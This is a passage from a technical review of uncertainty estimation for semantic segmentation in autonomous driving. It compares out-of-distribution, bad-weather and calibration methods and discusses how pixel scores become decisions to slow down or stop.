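All the leading detectors above learn from extra images or start from a large pretrained model, and most do both. Two recent lines of work avoid training on examples of unknown objects.

The first approach, described in *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (Varghese, Hueger and Maag, 2026), uses two public models as they are, with no training. The second approach trains an ordinary segmentation network with a different loss, so that it outputs amounts of evidence. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation via Wasserstein-Based Evidential Uncertainty* (Brosch, Eldesokey and colleagues) introduced this version in December 2025, and the same group extended it in October 2026 in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Wasserstein-Based Evidential Uncertainty for Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*.

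The table gives AP on the two tracks and on the road-only version of LostAndFound.

| Score | What it needs | Anomaly track | Obstacle track | LostAndFound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | nothing | 28.0 | 15.7 | 30.1 |
| Softmax entropy | nothing | 30.0 | 28.4 | 47.1 |
| Evidential, 2025 | training with a new loss | 54.3 | 30.7 | 50.4 |
| Evidential, 2026 | training with a new loss | 57.9 | 7.1 | 62.9 |
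| Road confidence | two large pretrained models | 14.6 | 51.3 | 71.5 |

#### Looking for holes in the road

Varghese and colleagues don't look for unknown objects directly. They ask SAM 2, a general model that outlines whatever a user points at, to outline the road. If ℓ is its logit for "road" at a pixel, the uncertainty score is

s = 1 − σ(ℓ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns a logit into a probability. A box on the road gets a low logit and therefore a high score.

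The AP depends on which points and boxes are supplied. With a single point at the bottom of the image, the AP on LostAndFound was 4.5. Using three points on the road and two above it raised the AP to 24.5, and adding a box around the lower 70% of the image raised it to 71.1. These positions assume a typical forward-facing camera, and a point meant to mark the road can land on an obstacle close to the car.

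A second model, Depth Anything V2, then estimates depth from the same image. For each suspicious region, the method compares the median depth inside it with the median depth of a ring of road around it. If the two are almost equal, the region is probably a manhole cover or a painted line, and the method discards it. This step removes whole regions without changing the pixel scores. It raised F1 from 48.9 to 49.6 on LostAndFound and from 23.0 to 33.7 on a set of street videos.

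The method does no better than chance on the anomaly track because many of the objects there are not on the road. Varghese and colleagues state that they designed it for road obstacles. The method is "training-free" only in the sense that nothing new has to be trained. Every image still passes through two large networks, which takes more computation than a single pass.

#### Evidence instead of probabilities

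The evidential network runs once per image and needs no second model. For each class it turns the logit into a non-negative amount of evidence, e(c), by replacing negative values with zero. With C classes,

α(c) = e(c) + 1, S = Σ α(c), p(c) = α(c) / S, U = C / S.

The uncertainty score U is the number of classes divided by S, where S is the total evidence plus one for each class. With 19 classes and no evidence for any of them, S is 19 and U is 1. If a pixel has 171 units of evidence for road, S is 190 and U falls to 0.1. U is also 0.1 if the same 171 units are split equally between road and pavement. Like the maximum logit, this score can fail to reflect a tie between two known classes, so it is better for detecting unknown objects than ordinary errors.

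The new part is the loss. Evidential networks usually learn by squared error, which Brosch and colleagues blame for pushing predictions towards full confidence. They replace most of it with a Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability one must move, and how far, to turn the prediction into the correct answer. They treat all classes as equally far apart, so the distance reduces to

L = 1 − p(y),

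where y is the true class.

It is doubtful whether this loss discourages overconfidence as intended. Suppose 60% of a set of identical-looking pixels are pavement and 40% are road. If the network assigns pavement a probability p, the average loss is 0.6(1 − p) + 0.4p, or 0.6 − 0.2p. This is lowest at p = 1, so the loss favours full confidence on an ambiguous pixel, whereas plain squared error is lowest at the true proportion, 60%. In practice, the group also includes squared error, with a weight of 0.45. If the small variance term is ignored, the combined loss in this example is lowest when p is about 71%.

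The mixed loss nevertheless improved AP on the anomaly track considerably. On the other two tests in the table, the 2025 version beats softmax entropy by only two or three points, even in one of its better settings. With the full loss and the weights the group preferred for LostAndFound, AP on the obstacle track was 2.8, far below that of softmax confidence.

The 2026 paper varies the order of the Wasserstein distance, an exponent that changes how strongly large mismatches count. It reports one fixed setting for the DeepLabv3+ network, which scores an AP of 7.1 on the obstacle track, less than half that of softmax confidence. The paper's conclusion nonetheless claims "particularly clear gains" there. AP on LostAndFound also varies widely with small changes in the weight of the loss term that rewards well-shaped regions. It is 47.5 at a weight of 0.70, 62.9 at 0.75 and 27.4 at 0.80. These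 differences look more like chance variation between training runs than a real optimum at 0.75.

Labelling accuracy also fell. With the second-order distance, DeepLabv3+ averaged 56.1% mIoU across the settings, compared with 80.1% after ordinary training, a larger drop than the void class caused on Fishyscapes. SegFormer lost only about 3.5 points of mIoU, and its best settings reached an AP of 64.5 on the anomaly track and 42.1 on the obstacle track. Those are strong results for one pass without any negatives, but the group chose those settings after seeing the test scores. High-entropy training on COCO images had already passed 85 AP on both tracks in 2021.

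## Fog, rain, night and other degraded images

Every object in a foggy street may belong to one of the training classes, but fog removes the contrast and detail that distinguish one class from another, often across the whole frame. Darkness, heavy rain, snow and sensor noise do similar damage. This differs from the problem of an unknown object, which fits none of the training classes but usually appears in an otherwise normal image.

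Degraded images raise both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The uncertainty is aleatoric where fog completely hides a distant cyclist, and epistemic where the cyclist is faintly visible and the network fails only because it never trained on fog.

On degraded images, an uncertainty score can fail by staying low on pixels that the network mislabels, or by rising across the whole frame so that it no longer distinguishes those pixels from correctly labeled ones. The table shows both failures with invented scores for five pixels, all of which the network labels correctly in clear weather.

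| Pixel | Label in fog | Score in clear weather | Score in fog, if it stays low | Score in fog, if it rises everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road ahead | correct | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| Nearby car | correct | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Kerb | correct | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Distant person | wrong | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| Distant truck | wrong | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.52 |

With a threshold of 0.2, the system accepts both errors if the uncertainty score stays low in the fog, and rejects even the road ahead if the score rises everywhere. Within the foggy image, the AUROC for finding errors is 50 in both cases, the same as chance. When the foggy image is pooled with the clear one, the AUROC is 38 for the score that stays low and 81 for the score that rises everywhere. A pooled test therefore gives a higher AUROC to a score that rises in bad weather, even if it doesn't separate wrong pixels from correct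 ones.

### Real bad weather in ACDC

*ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) provides 4,006 labelled road images from Switzerland, about a quarter each from fog, rain, snow and night. Each has a matching photograph of the same place in clear daylight. Annotators first labelled the degraded image alone, leaving a pixel blank if they were unsure of its class. They then used the clear photograph and the original video to fill in blanks and correct mistakes. Pixels whose label changed in this second stage count as "invalid", meaning that a person could not reliably identify them from the degraded image alone.

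The networks in the uncertainty test had trained on ACDC, so fog and darkness were familiar to them. Each network outputs a label and a confidence between 0 and 1 for every pixel. At a given threshold, pixels with lower confidence count as "predicted invalid", and each class gets a modified IoU:

UIoU = (TP + TI) / (TP + TI + FP + FN + FI)

TI (true invalid) is the number of invalid pixels that the confidence map marks as invalid, and FI (false invalid) is the number of valid pixels that it marks as invalid. The final measure, AUIoU, averages the result over thresholds from 0 to 1. If the confidence is 100% everywhere, no pixel is marked as invalid and AUIoU equals the ordinary mIoU.

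Sakaridis and colleagues compared this constant confidence with maximum softmax probability and with an oracle that takes its confidence from the annotators' map of invalid pixels. The table gives AUIoU for DeepLabv3+.

| Confidence map | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% everywhere | 68.7 | 59.2 | 73.5 | 70.5 | 70.0 |
| Softmax confidence | 66.4 | 59.1 | 70.6 | 67.9 | 67.8 |
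| Oracle | 73.1 | 67.1 | 75.0 | 72.0 | 73.3 |

Across three networks and these five columns, softmax confidence did worse than no confidence estimate in 13 of 15 comparisons. It tied one and won one, both with the older DeepLabv2. The oracle gains most at night, when darkness hides large parts of the scene. Sakaridis and colleagues conclude that softmax "is not a good proxy for confidence".

The measure puts softmax at a disadvantage, though, because it depends on the confidence values as well as their order. Suppose 100 road pixels are all clearly visible, and the network labels 90 of them correctly with a confidence of 0.8 and 10 wrongly with 0.4. Every correct pixel then ranks above every wrong one. For thresholds up to 0.8, UIoU for road is 90%. Above 0.8 every pixel is predicted invalid and UIoU is zero, so the average over all thresholds is 0.8 × 90, or 72%. A constant confidence of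 1 would score 90%. Raising the 0.8 confidences to 0.99 would increase the network's score to 89% without changing the order of any two pixels.

AUIoU also rewards low confidence where a *person* could not identify the scene, while error detection rewards low confidence where the *network* is wrong. ACDC therefore gives good evidence that raw softmax confidence is a poor indicator of visibility, but weak evidence about how well it ranks errors. Training for this task did not easily solve it either. When Sakaridis and colleagues trained an outlier detector from Bevandić's group with the invalid masks, its AUIoU was 52.0%, against 53.0% for constant confidence.

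### Increasing the shift by degrees

Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested how scores behave as conditions slowly worsen. They were mainly interested in newer single-pass methods, three of which they adapted to segmentation:

- **SNGP** limits how far each layer can stretch distances between inputs, and replaces the last layer with a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows away from the training data.
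- **DDU** uses the same limit but fits one Gaussian per class to the network's features. Features with a low density count as uncertain.
- **MIR** also fits Gaussians to the features, but trains the network to reconstruct the image from them, so that they keep more of its content.

One test set, Cityscapes-C, contains images with 15 artificial corruptions, including sensor-like noise and motion blur, at five levels of severity. The other, CARLA-C, comes from a driving simulator. The training images are set at midday. In the test images, the sun sinks in small steps to five degrees below the horizon, and rain increases in four steps.

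Postels and colleagues measure how well a score ranks correct pixels above wrong ones. They call this "calibration", but it is error detection in this report's terms. Besides AUROC, they report rAULC, which is based on the accuracy of the accepted pixels at every coverage level and scaled so that a random ranking gets 0 and a perfect one gets 100.

| Score | Cityscapes-C AUROC | Cityscapes-C rAULC | CARLA-C AUROC | CARLA-C rAULC |
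|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 81.5 | 73.7 | 85.4 | 81.8 |
| MC dropout | 84.6 | 78.5 | 84.3 | 73.0 |
| Deep ensemble | 83.5 | 75.1 | 86.3 | 81.2 |
| SNGP | 83.3 | 75.9 | 85.3 | 81.3 |
| DDU | 73.1 | 54.2 | 46.7 | −3.8 |
| MIR | 72.9 | 56.4 | 74.4 | 61.9 |

DDU did worse than chance in the simulator, where its uncertainty was on average higher on correct pixels than on wrong ones. Postels and colleagues suggest that feature density fails because it depends on a single set of weights. It can show that an input is unusual, which helps with unknown inputs, but it doesn't account for what other, equally good networks would have predicted.

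Softmax entropy performs surprisingly well. Its AUROC is two to three points below MC dropout and the ensemble on artificial corruptions, and in the simulator it is one point below the ensemble and one above MC dropout. SNGP is slightly behind softmax entropy on both measures in Postels and colleagues' simulator results, although they write that SNGP consistently outperforms it.

These results pool all levels of severity, so an uncertainty score can do well partly because it rises in bad conditions. Results also depend on whether the test evaluates whole images or pixels. The paper's first version compared uncertainty with the accuracy of whole images, and the single-pass methods clearly beat softmax in changing weather. They no longer have that lead in the later test, which evaluates pixels.

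A good average can also hide a dangerous failure. In an example with the sun below the horizon, every network labelled almost the entire sky "building", and the softmax network was the most confident in that label. Its uncertainty was high only along the outlines of objects and stayed low across the large, connected region it had mislabelled.

Disagreement between networks can also become less reliable for finding errors as images look less like the training data. *Mitigating Distributional Shift in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation from Unlabelled Data* (2024) tested networks on drives through London, the New Forest and Scotland, which look progressively less like the training images. A network trained only on Cityscapes had accuracies of 57%, 54% and 39% on them, respectively. The AUROC of an ensemble's mutual information for finding errors rose by 13.7% from London to the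 New Forest, as more of the errors came from unfamiliar scenery, then fell by 16.3% from the New Forest to Scotland.

### How far confidence falls when accuracy falls

Confidence values matter as well as their ranking, because a car has to use a threshold that engineers chose in advance. In *Closer Look at the Uncertainty Estimation in Semantic Segmentation under Distributional Shift*, Cygert, Wróblewski and colleagues (2021) measured how these values drift. They trained DeepLabv3+ on Cityscapes and tested it on BDD, an American dataset that includes rain, snow and night drives. They trained some networks on altered images, either with random colour changes or repainted in the style of various paintings.

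| Network | Accuracy on BDD | Calibration error on Cityscapes | Calibration error on BDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 83.9% | 1.49% | 9.55% |
| Colour changes | 89.4% | 1.36% | 5.07% |
| Painting styles | 89.8% | 1.18% | 4.56% |
| Five networks, altered images | 91.7% | 0.29% | 1.09% |

The ordinary network's accuracy fell from 95.5% on Cityscapes to 83.9% on the unfamiliar images of BDD. If nearly all of its calibration error is overconfidence, its mean confidence fell only from about 97% to 93%, roughly a third as much as its accuracy.

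Altering the training images removes about half of the calibration error on BDD and adds no computation in the car. The ensemble removes most of the remaining error but needs five networks. Its members differ in architecture as well as training images, so it is more varied than a standard deep ensemble.

The ensemble also ranks pixels better, at least after a larger shift. Cygert and colleagues trained on images from a computer game and tested on Cityscapes. At 95% precision, they found a recall of 56.5% for the softmax confidence of a single network and 71.2% for the ensemble. Accuracy was 82% for the single network and 86% for the ensemble, so by the identity in Section 1, about 49% and 65% of all pixels could be accepted at that precision. The ensemble's higher accuracy explains only a small part of this gap, since with perfect ranking the shares would have been 86% and 91%.

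Temperature scaling is the obvious low-compute fix, but a temperature that suits clear weather is only partly right for bad weather. In *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation*, Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues (2026) fitted a temperature on 50 ordinary Cityscapes images and applied it to an ensemble of five networks.

| Method | Calibration error, clean | Mild corruption | Strong corruption |
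|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, softmax | 6.3% | 7.0% | 15.3% |
| Ensemble | 4.4% | 4.6% | 8.7% |
| Ensemble with temperature scaling | 1.1% | 3.9% | 6.2% |

The temperature removes three quarters of the ensemble's calibration error on clean images, but less than a third under strong corruption. More flexible calibration methods can be harmful because they may change the labels. One of those that Kirscher and colleagues tested changed 11% of the labels under strong corruption and made the segmentation much worse.

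### A pretrained network in rain and fog

The most recent comparison uses a network with far more pretraining. In *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation*, Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich (2026) added a simple decoder to the image encoder of SAM 2 and trained the result on Cityscapes. They tested it on ordinary Cityscapes images and on versions with the heaviest available synthetic rain and fog.

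They compared four methods with a baseline, the softmax entropy of a single pass. MC dropout uses ten passes. Test-time augmentation flips and rescales the image and averages the predictions. The sub-ensemble has ten decoders on one shared encoder, which takes less computation than ten full networks. The evidential network has a second output that gives amounts of evidence, as in Section 6.

To test error detection, Landgraf and colleagues set the threshold at each image's median uncertainty, so the system accepts the more certain half of the pixels. "Errors flagged" is the share of all wrong pixels that fall in the other half, which would be 50% for a random score. "Accepted and correct" is the accuracy of the accepted half. Each cell gives the results for clear images, rain and fog, in that order.

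| Method | Milliseconds per image | mIoU (%) | Calibration error (%) | Errors flagged (%) | Accepted and correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 59 | 76.6 / 46.7 / 54.0 | 0.95 / 5.09 / 3.09 | 76.2 / 80.9 / 80.1 | 92.6 / 92.7 / 89.5 |
| Test-time augmentation | 203 | 76.8 / 49.0 / 56.5 | 1.76 / 0.84 / 7.46 | 81.3 / 83.9 / 77.4 | 94.3 / 93.4 / 88.5 |
| MC dropout | 656 | 76.1 / 49.4 / 54.5 | 1.30 / 5.33 / 5.67 | 80.2 / 78.3 / 81.4 | 93.5 / 92.3 / 90.4 |
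| Sub-ensemble | 315 | 74.4 / 45.7 / 51.1 | 0.65 / 7.07 / 4.82 | 91.7 / 83.2 / 89.5 | 96.9 / 92.7 / 93.4 |
| Evidential | 73 | 70.8 / 40.9 / 51.0 | 4.97 / 12.24 / 14.26 | 51.1 / 75.1 / 67.1 | 84.4 / 89.7 / 83.6 |

In rain, mIoU falls by 30 points, yet softmax entropy flags a slightly larger share of the errors than in clear weather. Methods that take more computation lose much of their advantage in rain. The sub-ensemble flags 16 percentage points more of the errors than softmax on clear images but only two more in rain, and MC dropout falls behind softmax despite taking eleven times as long to run. In fog, the sub-ensemble is clearly the best at flagging errors. Test-time augmentation is the best-calibrated method in rain but the second worst in fog, so no method is best on every measure in every condition.

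The evidential network is the only other method that needs about one pass, and it performs worst almost everywhere. On clear images it flags 51% of the errors, barely more than flagging half the pixels at random would catch.

These results look better than they would in a car because the threshold is each image's median uncertainty. If fog doubles the uncertainty of every pixel, the median doubles too, and the system still accepts the same half. The test therefore can't show whether the overall level of uncertainty rises in bad weather. Softmax's calibration error is five times higher in rain than in clear weather, so its values do drift, and a threshold fixed in clear weather would accept a different share of errors in rain. The distilled student in Section 4 had the same weakness, since its mean uncertainty rose less in fog and rain than its teacher's.

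Landgraf and colleagues may have counted void pixels, such as the car's bonnet, as errors. On clear images, 7.4% of the accepted half is wrong, and this half contains 23.8% of all errors, so the overall error rate must be about 0.5 × 7.4 ÷ 0.238, or 15.5%. But the network of Cygert and colleagues, with a similar mIoU, labelled 95.5% of the pixels of the same validation images correctly. If void pixels were counted, ten decoders that never learned a label for the bonnet might well disagree about it, which would make the sub-ensemble look better than it is at finding ordinary errors. The apparent improvement of softmax in rain could also come partly from a different mix of void pixels and real mistakes.

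### Mixtures of experts

A mixture of experts combines several networks, the experts, with a small extra network called a gate, which decides how much weight each expert gets for the current image. If expert e gives class c the probability pₑ(c) and the gate gives that expert the weight wₑ, the mixture's probability is

p(c) = Σ wₑ pₑ(c), summed over the experts.

*Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation* tests whether disagreement between the experts can serve as an uncertainty score. Both experts are DeepLabv3+ networks trained on A2D2 images, one on city streets and the other on motorways. The paper compares the mixture with a plain average of the same two experts and with two passes of MC dropout, under 19 kinds of image corruption. With two experts, the mixture takes about as much computation as the observer network in Section 5.

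The team reports that the mixture's uncertainty identifies errors in corrupted images more reliably than the plain average's does, although the plain average often has a lower calibration error. Part of the evidence is PAvPU, the share of image patches that are either accurate and certain or inaccurate and uncertain. The table gives the area under the PAvPU curve over all thresholds.

| Score | MC dropout, 2 passes | Plain average | Mixture |
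|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the combined prediction | 87.6 | 79.5 | 79.0 |
| Mutual information | 84.8 | 78.0 | 93.2 |

The mixture leads by a wide margin with mutual information but comes last with entropy. The measure is also a problem because most patches are accurate, so a score that hardly ever flags anything is right about most of them. With mutual information, MC dropout flagged at most 14% of the inaccurate patches at any threshold, yet it gets a higher total than the plain average, which flagged up to 77%.

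The gate's entropy barely differed between familiar roads and a set of scenes that appeared in neither expert's training. It therefore gave little warning that an image suited neither expert, which the gate could have signalled by dividing its weight evenly. On clean Cityscapes images, mixtures of up to ten experts had a slightly lower mIoU than MC dropout and plain averages, and no better calibration error. The study includes no ordinary single-pass softmax score, so it doesn't show whether a second expert is worth the extra computation.

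### Do stronger networks solve the problem?

One reply to all this is that better pretrained networks will make fewer mistakes in bad weather, so the quality of the uncertainty score will matter less. Two quantities are involved, and their product is what endangers a car:

wrong pixels accepted = share of pixels that are wrong × share of those errors that the score misses

Suppose an old network mislabels 20% of a foggy image and its uncertainty score misses 20% of those errors. The system then accepts wrong labels on 4% of the image. If a new network mislabels only 8% of the image but its score misses 30% of the errors, the system accepts wrong labels on 2.4%, even though the new score is worse at detecting errors.

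Pretraining seems to reduce errors. The SAM 2 network reached 46.7% mIoU in heavy rain and 54.0% in thick fog, while Landgraf's older distilled student reached 36.1% and 49.3% on similar synthetic images. In clear weather the two are only three points apart. Still, the SAM 2 network loses well over a third of its clear-weather mIoU in heavy rain.

Good results in clear weather are a poor guide to results in bad weather. An HRNet trained on Cityscapes scored 80.4% mIoU on Cityscapes but only 35.3% on ACDC, where the older RefineNet scored 43.7%. Training on bad weather helped far more than using a newer design. HRNet reached 75.0% on ACDC after training on it. When Sakaridis and colleagues trained HRNet on both datasets together, it reached 74.8% on ACDC and 81.2% on Cityscapes, so its clear-weather performance did not drop. Training on one adverse condition also helps in others. A DeepLabv3+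 trained only on fog reached 40.7% at night, compared with 25.0% after clear-weather training and 59.2% after training on night images.

Evidence that stronger networks *flag* their errors better is more mixed. In the BRAVO challenge from Section 5, softmax confidence from a large DINOv2 network separated correct from wrong pixels well, but a much smaller transformer with poor labels scored only three AUROC points lower.

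In the SAM 2 study, the system accepted wrong predictions for 3.7% of all pixels in clear weather, 3.7% in rain and 5.2% in fog. Rejecting pixels by softmax entropy therefore fully offset the extra errors in rain but not in fog, and it did so in rain only because the system rejected half of every image.

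## From pixel scores to a decision to slow down or stop

A car can act on an uncertainty map only if some rule turns the map's two million scores into one action. Engineers can choose a threshold on validation images. The system then accepts the pixels that score below it, combines the remaining pixels into a judgement on the image or the path ahead, and starts a fallback if that judgement is bad enough. The fallback can be a warning, a lower speed, a handover to the driver or a stop.

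### Choosing the threshold

If engineers choose a threshold that gives 95% precision on validation images, precision should also be close to 95% on new images from the same conditions. It may vary more than you would expect from the number of pixels, because consecutive frames, such as those in CamVid, look very similar.

The threshold doesn't guarantee the same precision in other conditions. Section 7 showed that confidence values drift in bad weather, but precision can fall even if they don't. Suppose a threshold accepts 90% of the correct pixels and 30% of the wrong ones, in both clear weather and fog. If the network mislabels 5% of pixels in clear weather, the accepted pixels include 85.5% of the image labeled correctly and 1.5% labeled wrongly, a precision of 98.3%. If it mislabels 30% in fog, they include 63% labeled correctly and 9% labeled wrongly, and precision falls to 87.5%. Keeping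 precision at 95% in fog while still accepting 90% of the correct pixels would require a score that lets through only 11% of the wrong ones.

A separate threshold for fog would help, but engineers need labelled foggy images to set it, and the car needs a reliable way to detect fog.

### Combining the pixels

A Cityscapes frame has 2048 × 1024 pixels, so a false-alarm rate of 1% means about 21,000 pixels are wrongly flagged. Assuming a focal length of 2,260 pixels, a box half a metre wide and high covers only about 510 pixels at 50 metres. The false alarms outnumber the box's pixels by about forty to one.

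The box barely affects the frame's average score, which rises by only 0.00024 even if all the box's pixels go from a score of 0 to 1. A rule like Trigger 75% in Section 5, which depends on the share of accepted pixels, is just as insensitive. The maximum score is too sensitive, because almost every frame contains a class border with a high score. It can also mislead about the weather. For Holder and Shafique's distilled student, the maximum was generally lower on unfamiliar images.

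Both summaries discard information about the shape of the flagged regions. False alarms along borders form thin lines, while the box is a solid block. If the system strips three pixels from every edge of each flagged region, lines up to six pixels wide disappear and the box keeps a core of 17 × 17 pixels. The same step would delete a plank ten centimetres high at that distance, because the plank is less than five pixels high in the image.

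Another option is to check the pixel scores only along the path the car is about to take. That path should come from the steering angle and the camera's position rather than from the predicted road pixels. If the network labels a box on the road "building", a mask made of predicted road pixels would leave out the box.

#### Averages that follow the weather

Frame averages are better suited to conditions that affect the whole image. Vogt, Buehler and Schutera (2023), in *Defensive Perception*, tested one at the car-parts maker ZF, using MC dropout on American road images. The network runs five times, and each run votes for one class per pixel. If v(c) is the share of votes for class c, the pixel's score is

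u = 1 − exp(max v(c)) / Σ exp v(c), summed over the classes with at least one vote.

A pixel scores 0 when the runs agree, 0.35 when they split 4–1 and 0.45 when they split 3–2. Because the first dissenting vote adds far more than the second, the frame average is roughly proportional to the number of pixels on which the runs disagree. In the example heat maps, these pixels lie along the edges of objects both by day and at night, and at night they also appear in the sky and on poorly lit road.

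Vogt and colleagues trained one network on daytime images and another on clear-weather images, then compared each frame's average score with its actual error. The rank correlation was 0.68 by day, 0.77 at night, 0.71 in rain and 0.66 in snow, so the average score gives a fair idea of which frames have high error. Vogt and colleagues propose several thresholds, for issuing a notification, slowing down and moving to a safe state, but they don't report how often each would trigger or how often it would be wrong.

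They also describe a version that needs far less computation, which runs dropout once per frame and compares the votes across consecutive frames. The same pass can supply the labels, since the network's error stayed at 21% up to a dropout rate of 0.4. But this score also rises when the scene moves. With nine frames, the average score rose from 0.065 at 30 frames per second to 0.118 at the lowest frame rate tested. Driving faster also increases the change between frames, so a fixed threshold could trigger on a motorway but not in a car park, even if the labels were equally good.

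### Counting the errors that get through

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics*, Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues at Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, assume a system that uses a prediction when it is certain and switches to a verified fallback when it is uncertain. A car's designers need to know how many errors remain even with the fallback and how often the fallback interrupts normal driving, and the paper proposes one measure for each.

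- Remaining error rate (RER) = predictions that are certain but wrong ÷ all predictions
- Remaining accuracy rate (RAR) = predictions that are certain and correct ÷ all predictions

RER, calculated in Section 7, is the share of all pixels accepted with a wrong label, and RAR is the share accepted with a correct one. Their sum is coverage, and RAR ÷ (RER + RAR) is precision. By plotting RAR against RER for every threshold, designers can start from the error they can tolerate and see how much normal operation is left.

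Henne and colleagues tested five methods on small images, each with a single label. On CIFAR-10, a suitable threshold cut RER from almost 12% to 2%, with RAR at 75%. The system would then accept 77% of the images, classify 97.4% of those correctly, and go into fallback on the other 23%. A car that went into fallback on nearly a quarter of images would be useless, so the network needs either better labels or a better score.

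Deep ensembles had the best curves on all three datasets. Softmax confidence did surprisingly well on German traffic signs, close to MC dropout with 100 passes, but its curve ended early, at a higher RER than the other methods could reach. This may be partly because the test raised the thresholds in steps of 0.005, so the highest was 0.995, and an overconfident network can put many right and wrong predictions above that. Finer steps might still separate some of the right predictions from the wrong ones.

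The runner-up on CIFAR-10 needs only one pass. This method, learned confidence, adds an output c between 0 and 1 to the network. In training, the class probabilities p are mixed with the true label y before the loss is computed:

p′ = c p + (1 − c) y, with loss −log p′(true class) − λ log c

A low c reduces the first term of the loss by bringing in more of the true label, but it increases the second. The loss is therefore lowest when c is low only where the network would otherwise be wrong. The comparison isn't quite even, because Henne and colleagues used a 16-layer network for this method and a six-layer one for most of the others.

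RER also treats all errors alike. Henne and colleagues give the example of a network that confidently classifies a pedestrian as a static object, but their measure counts this the same as confusing two kinds of tree. For road scenes, engineers would need at least a separate RER for people and other vulnerable road users in the car's path.

### Warnings in a driving simulator

In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) measured whether high uncertainty comes before a driving failure, meaning that the simulated car leaves the track. Their network takes a camera image and outputs a steering angle rather than pixel labels. The uncertainty score is the variance of that angle across dropout passes or ensemble members.

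The networks were trained on sunny drives at up to 30 mph. The test recordings contain 265 failures in three groups: extreme conditions, such as darkness combined with rain, snow or fog; milder bad weather; and sunny drives with deliberately faulty networks.

Grewal and colleagues took the highest score in each time window of a sunny drive, fitted a gamma distribution to these maxima and set the threshold at one of its quantiles. For the ensembles they chose 99.9%. With one-second windows, that should mean one false alarm in about 17 minutes of sunny driving. The strictest quantile they tried, 99.999%, would mean one in 28 hours. No test lap lasts nearly that long, so that threshold depends on the assumed shape of the distribution's tail.

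In the table, recall is the share of failures with a warning beforehand, and precision is the share of warnings that were correct. Each cell lists precision, then recall, averaged over windows one, two and three seconds before the failure. SelfOracle and ThirdEye are earlier monitors. SelfOracle measures how badly a second network reconstructs the camera image, and ThirdEye uses maps of the image regions that influence the steering.

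| Monitor | Extreme conditions | Milder weather | Faulty network in sunshine |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout, 32 passes | 22% / 96% | 26% / 83% | 63% / 95% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 42% / 100% | 91% / 89% | 100% / 92% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% / 100% | 91% / 90% | 98% / 93% |
| SelfOracle | 72% / 95% | 44% / 84% | 65% / 57% |
| ThirdEye | 19% / 94% | 12% / 75% | 43% / 95% |

All five monitors catch most failures in bad weather, so they differ mainly in false alarms. In extreme conditions, MC dropout raises about 3.5 false alarms for every correct warning, and the ensemble of five raises 1.4. The abstract's claim that ensembles found most failures "without any false alarms" holds in those conditions for the ensemble of 50, but not for the ensemble of five, which a car could run more easily.

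SelfOracle misses 43% of the failures of faulty steering networks. The test images are ordinary sunny ones, which it reconstructs well, and it never examines the steering network, where the fault lies. A monitor that only measures how familiar an image looks cannot detect such errors.

Failures are harder to predict further in advance. In milder weather, the recall of the ensemble of five falls from 97% two seconds before the failure to 70% three seconds before, when the car is still about 40 metres from the point of failure. Its precision falls from 100% to 72%.

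These rates are probably optimistic, because Grewal and colleagues chose the best quantile for each method after seeing the test results. They also give conflicting accounts of whether the false alarms come from sunny drives or difficult ones, so readers can't convert the precision into false alarms per hour. The study replayed existing recordings, so no warning ever slowed the simulated car, and the study didn't test whether the fallback would have prevented the failures.

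### A race car that slows down by entropy

*Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which uncertainty helped control the speed of a small driverless race car on a track marked by traffic cones. A classifier uses the whole camera image to predict whether the track ahead is straight or bends to the left or right, with three degrees of sharpness for each side. It can assign belief to sets of classes, such as "easy or medium left", before converting that belief into a probability for each class. It was right on 75.5% of 184 test images, against 67.9% for an ordinary network.

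The controller reduces the requested speed in steps as the entropy of these probabilities rises:

- Below 2.2: full requested speed
- 2.2 to 2.3: 90%
- 2.3 to 2.4: 80%
- 2.4 to 2.6: 60%
- 2.6 and above: stop

These thresholds make sense only if the entropy is in bits. With seven classes, its maximum is 2.81 bits. With natural logarithms the maximum would be 1.95, and the car would never slow down. The next table applies the rule to invented predictions.

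| Prediction | Entropy (bits) | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly straight | 0 | 100% |
| Even split between sharp left and sharp right | 1.00 | 100% |
| Even split between four classes | 2.00 | 100% |
| Even split between five classes | 2.32 | 80% |
| Even split between six classes | 2.58 | 60% |
| Even split between all seven | 2.81 | stop |

Entropy doesn't measure how much the alternatives differ for the driver, so the car would go at full speed into a fork where the classifier assigns equal probability to sharp left and sharp right. A better rule would weight each pair of classes by the consequences of confusing them.

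On a regular track, the car kept its requested speed for about the first 35 seconds, then slowed briefly in more complex turns and nearly stopped in some tight sections. On a track with fallen and randomly placed cones, it drove much more slowly and often nearly stopped. Manchingal and colleagues present both runs as speed traces. They report no detection or false-alarm rates, and they don't compare crashes or lap times with the controller on and off. The experiment therefore shows that the mechanism works in a real vehicle, but not how much safety it adds.

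### When stopping is the hazard

A near-stop does little harm when a race car is driving alone on a familiar track, but on a motorway it could cause a collision from behind. In *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, Popa (2026) reported on two fatal US crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons, so it is unknown whether any uncertainty score or visibility check played a part. Even so, a designer can't treat stopping as the safe default and has to count false alarms as a risk.

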